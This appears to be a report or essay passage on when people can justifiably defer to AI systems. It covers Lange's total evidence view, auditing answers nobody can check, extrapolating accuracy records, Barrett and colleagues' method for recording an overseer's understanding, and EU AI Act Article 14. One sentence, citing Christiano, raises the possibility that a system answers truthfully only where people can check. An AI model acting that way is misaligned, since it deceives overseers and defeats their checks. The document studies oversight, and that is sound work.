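Authorities can lack information that the people who defer to them have. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor set off in his plane without answering, and Bocheński obeyed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may never have considered why his pupil had chosen the greater height.

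Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI makes such problems worse. Because a system generally performs so well, users may assume that its answer already accounts for everything they know. The system may also shape what information they see, and it gives no sign of doubt when it is wrong. If it gives no reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of its verdict has no others to replace them.

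Lange recommends a total evidence view, on which the AI's answer is a weighty reason that people combine with their other reasons. In practice, he says a user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a person or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees;
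- the user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise the user defers.

Suppose the system says that a factory will deliver the accelerator's magnets by June. It has been right about 95 per cent of such questions, so the odds in favour are 19 to 1. That morning the engineer hears that the factory has had a fire. If such news is 100 times as likely when a delivery is going to be late as when it is going to be on time, the new odds are

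19/1 × 1/100 = 19/100

which gives the June delivery only a 16 per cent chance. If she let the system's answer replace her own reasons, she would still expect the magnets in June.

This calculation assumes that the system didn't know about the fire. If it knew about the fire and also knew that a second factory had taken over the order, she would be wrong to lower the odds. So she needs to find out what the system took into account, which is often easier than finding out how it reached its answer. Jäger doubts that counting a reason twice is a general problem, because learning that an expert relies on your reason tells you that the reason is good. But that doesn't help here, because the system may have known about the fire and rightly set it aside.

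Lange's rule is closer to Zagzebski's than the name "total evidence" suggests. The user accepts the answer when none of the four conditions holds. The main difference is that the user has to keep watching for those conditions. To do that, an overseer must know where people have tested the system, what mistakes it tends to make and what information it had. Only the fourth condition is likely to require much knowledge of the subject.

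Lange thinks few current systems deserve this kind of deference, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close. He also expects his rule to protect experts' skills by keeping them involved. That seems optimistic, because a radiologist who has a reason to disagree once in 200 scans will get little practice from the other 199.

### Authorities that help people understand

Another of Jäger's objections to preemption is that people often consult an authority to understand something better. A teacher usually wants pupils to see which of their own reasons are good, which are bad and how much each should count, rather than drop them all and adopt the teacher's view. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and contrasts it with "Socratic" authorities, who may not know the answer themselves but can introduce new reasons and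 help people organize the ones they already have.

Jäger and Malfatti (2020), in *The social fabric of understanding*, go further and call fostering understanding a crucial function of epistemic authorities. Doing this takes a skill they call epistemic empathy. The accelerator engineer, for example, had a correct formula for the radius of a bend but wrongly thought it was enough to determine how small an electron ring could be. If she had replaced her reasons with "Use protons", she would have set aside the correct formula along with the mistake. A good teacher would show her what the formula leaves out.

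Overseers should want a system that teaches them the reasons for its answers, but that doesn't mean they should reject a reliable system that teaches badly. They can defer to it now and study the reasons later. Good teaching also doesn't prove that a system is reliable, since a system can teach a false theory well.

### Testing a process when nobody can check its answers

All these views depend on finding out how reliable the system is. A hospital can test a thermometer against a more accurate one, but there may be nothing more reliable to compare a decomposition with when it answers questions nobody can check.

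Some answers go unchecked only because checking is expensive. The official with the 1,000-page contract would need 33 hours to read it. If her city has thousands of such contracts, lawyers can pick 59 at random and read each in full. If the system were wrong about 5 per cent of them, the chance of finding no mistakes would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

If the lawyers find no errors, the city can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. The audit would take about 1,950 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and cover thousands of contracts. The audit works because the lawyers could have checked any of the answers.

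When nobody can check a whole answer, people can still test its parts. Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps that must all be right. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and mistakes are independent, the whole answer will be right only 37 per cent of the time. For the whole answer to be right 95 per cent of the time, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would need to check about 6,000 randomly chosen steps without finding a mistake.

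Testing steps separately would miss the mistake in the contract example, where each report was a fair summary of its pages but the city still got the wrong sum. Testers also have to find out whether the process brings the right pieces together. They could take 50 contracts they know well, add a definition to each that changes a clause hundreds of pages away, and see how often the final answer reflects the change. If it does in 45 of the 50, the process catches about 90 per cent of such traps, though the test can cover only the kinds of trap the testers have thought of.

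Some answers that nobody can check now will be easy to check later. A city could ask an AI system which of its 200 bridges will need major repairs within five years, lock the answers away and compare them with what happens. These tests are valuable because they cover answers that nobody could check when the system gave them. They don't help with a question like which of two transit designs would serve the city better, because the city will build only one of them.

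### What a good record shows about harder questions

Overseers will often have to rely on a system's record on questions that people can check. A good record shows that the system isn't bad at everything. How much more it shows depends on why people can't check the other questions.

The reason an overseer can't check an answer is sometimes unrelated to the question's difficulty. For example, a hospital can't check an AI system's cancer predictions for patients who later move abroad. Their scans are probably no harder to read than other patients', so the system's record with patients who stayed should apply to them too.

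More often, questions are uncheckable because they are long or complicated, which also makes them harder for the system. Suppose it answers 99 per cent of questions correctly when the answer depends on three clauses of a contract, and lawyers can't reliably check answers that depend on 30. If the system is equally likely to misread any clause, and any misreading spoils the answer, its accuracy on the harder questions will be

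0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

That is ten times as many wrong answers, even if nothing new goes wrong.

The overseer can test this prediction on questions people can still check. By the same reasoning, the system should get 97 per cent right when the answer depends on nine clauses. If it does, she has some reason to expect about 90 per cent at 30 clauses. If it gets only 85 per cent, longer questions are causing some further problem, and 90 per cent is far too high an estimate. She therefore learns more from how accuracy changes as questions get harder than from the average.

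Even a well-tested trend could stop holding somewhere between nine clauses and 30. The philosopher Duede argues that a record of past successes alone can't justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. Scientists may have better grounds for trusting an instrument like a thermometer, because they know how it works and what could make it inaccurate. Duede's claim may be too strong for predictions much like those people have already tested, but it seems right for new kinds of questions. For those, the overseer needs some reason to think that whatever made the system succeed before still applies. As Christiano pointed out, a record alone also can't rule out that the system answers truthfully only where people can check.

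An overseer can therefore accept the system's answer without understanding why it is right, but they still need to know what the system's track record covers, how the new question differs from the ones in that record, and why the difference shouldn't matter.

### Marking what is grasped and what is trusted

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to track this. The method starts from a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The decision-maker then writes a statement about their own understanding.

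For each part of the argument, the decision-maker claims either direct grasp or warranted deference. Direct grasp means they can reconstruct and defend the part themselves. Warranted deference means they can't, but they understand its role in the argument and can say why they trust the people who produced it. Barrett and colleagues treat warranted deference as a form of understanding.

The decision-maker also records what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. They can leave gaps that the decision doesn't depend on, but for any other gap they must close it, find good grounds to defer, or not decide.

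Suppose a transit director is considering whether to stop weekly track inspections and send crews only when the model that reads track vibrations warns of a crack. As before, 180 of its last 200 warnings were correct. Part of her record might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Her grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly crews can reach a crack | Direct | Yes | She can defend it herself |
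| How fast small cracks grow | Deferred to a metallurgist, whose tests she cites | Yes | She records her grounds |
| How the model weighs its readings | Its role only | No, if its error rates are known | She records the gap |
| How many cracks the model misses | None | Yes | She doesn't stop the inspections yet |

The last row matters most. The model's record includes how many of its warnings were correct, but not how many cracks produced no warning. If there were 240 cracks in that period, the model missed 60. The director can see this without understanding the vibration readings, but she must understand what the 90 per cent figure measures.

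Barrett and colleagues would then test her on five abilities:

- **Reason:** trace how the case for stopping inspections follows from the evidence.
- **Explain:** put that case in her own words, without AI help.
- **Predict:** say what might happen if the line bought heavier trains, which would change the vibrations.
- **Challenge:** find what is wrong with a plausible claim, such as that the model catches 90 per cent of cracks.
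- **Revise:** say what would make the case good enough, such as a year of weekly inspections alongside the model to count the cracks it misses.

These overlap heavily with the four questions about understanding, although revising a case is an additional skill. The decision-maker must also understand the system in its surroundings, what the decision is for, and why they are considering this decision instead of another. If the director can't say why the city shouldn't keep the inspections and add the model, her statement fails, even if she understands everything else.

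The record's weakness is that people can list only the gaps they notice. Barrett and colleagues suggest working through the argument with a fixed list of prompts and treating any unease as a reason to look harder. Judging that a gap doesn't matter can also take understanding. The director wrote that she needn't know how the model weighs its readings, but that is true only while the trains and tracks stay much the same. After the city buys heavier trains, the old error rates may no longer apply, and she may need someone who knows what the model responds to.

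A chief executive may defer to a head of technology, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that this chain of deference is justified.

The team wrote statements and designed tests for all five abilities, but has not yet given the tests to any decision-maker. Team members noticed gaps in their own understanding while writing the statements, even though they had helped build the argument. This is modest evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that people who pass the tests make better decisions.

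### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Companies must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" (European Commission, *Article 14*), monitor the system, remain aware that people tend to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, a company's compliance notes, also lists the ability to disregard or override the output and to stop the system safely.

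Article 14 therefore covers understanding what the system's output means and, to some extent, understanding the system itself. The five abilities don't include knowing the system's reasons for a particular output, although an overseer may sometimes need to know some of those reasons to interpret the output correctly. The article requires that overseers be enabled to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", but it doesn't say that they must understand every answer before acting on it.

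The original proposal was stricter. As quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), it called for overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. Hardly anyone could claim to understand a large neural network that well. The final text, with the words "properly" and "relevant", is closer to the method of Barrett and colleagues, which accepts some gaps in understanding if the decision doesn't depend on them. If Article 14 applied to the track model, the number of cracks the model misses would surely be a relevant limitation, but overseers might not need to know how much weight it gives each vibration reading.

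These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. They were due to apply to many such systems from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

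When the rules do apply, regulators will have to check whether overseers have the required understanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily do this. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but to test whether the transit director understands the track model's limits, the inspector would have to ask her a question such as what the 90 per cent leaves out.
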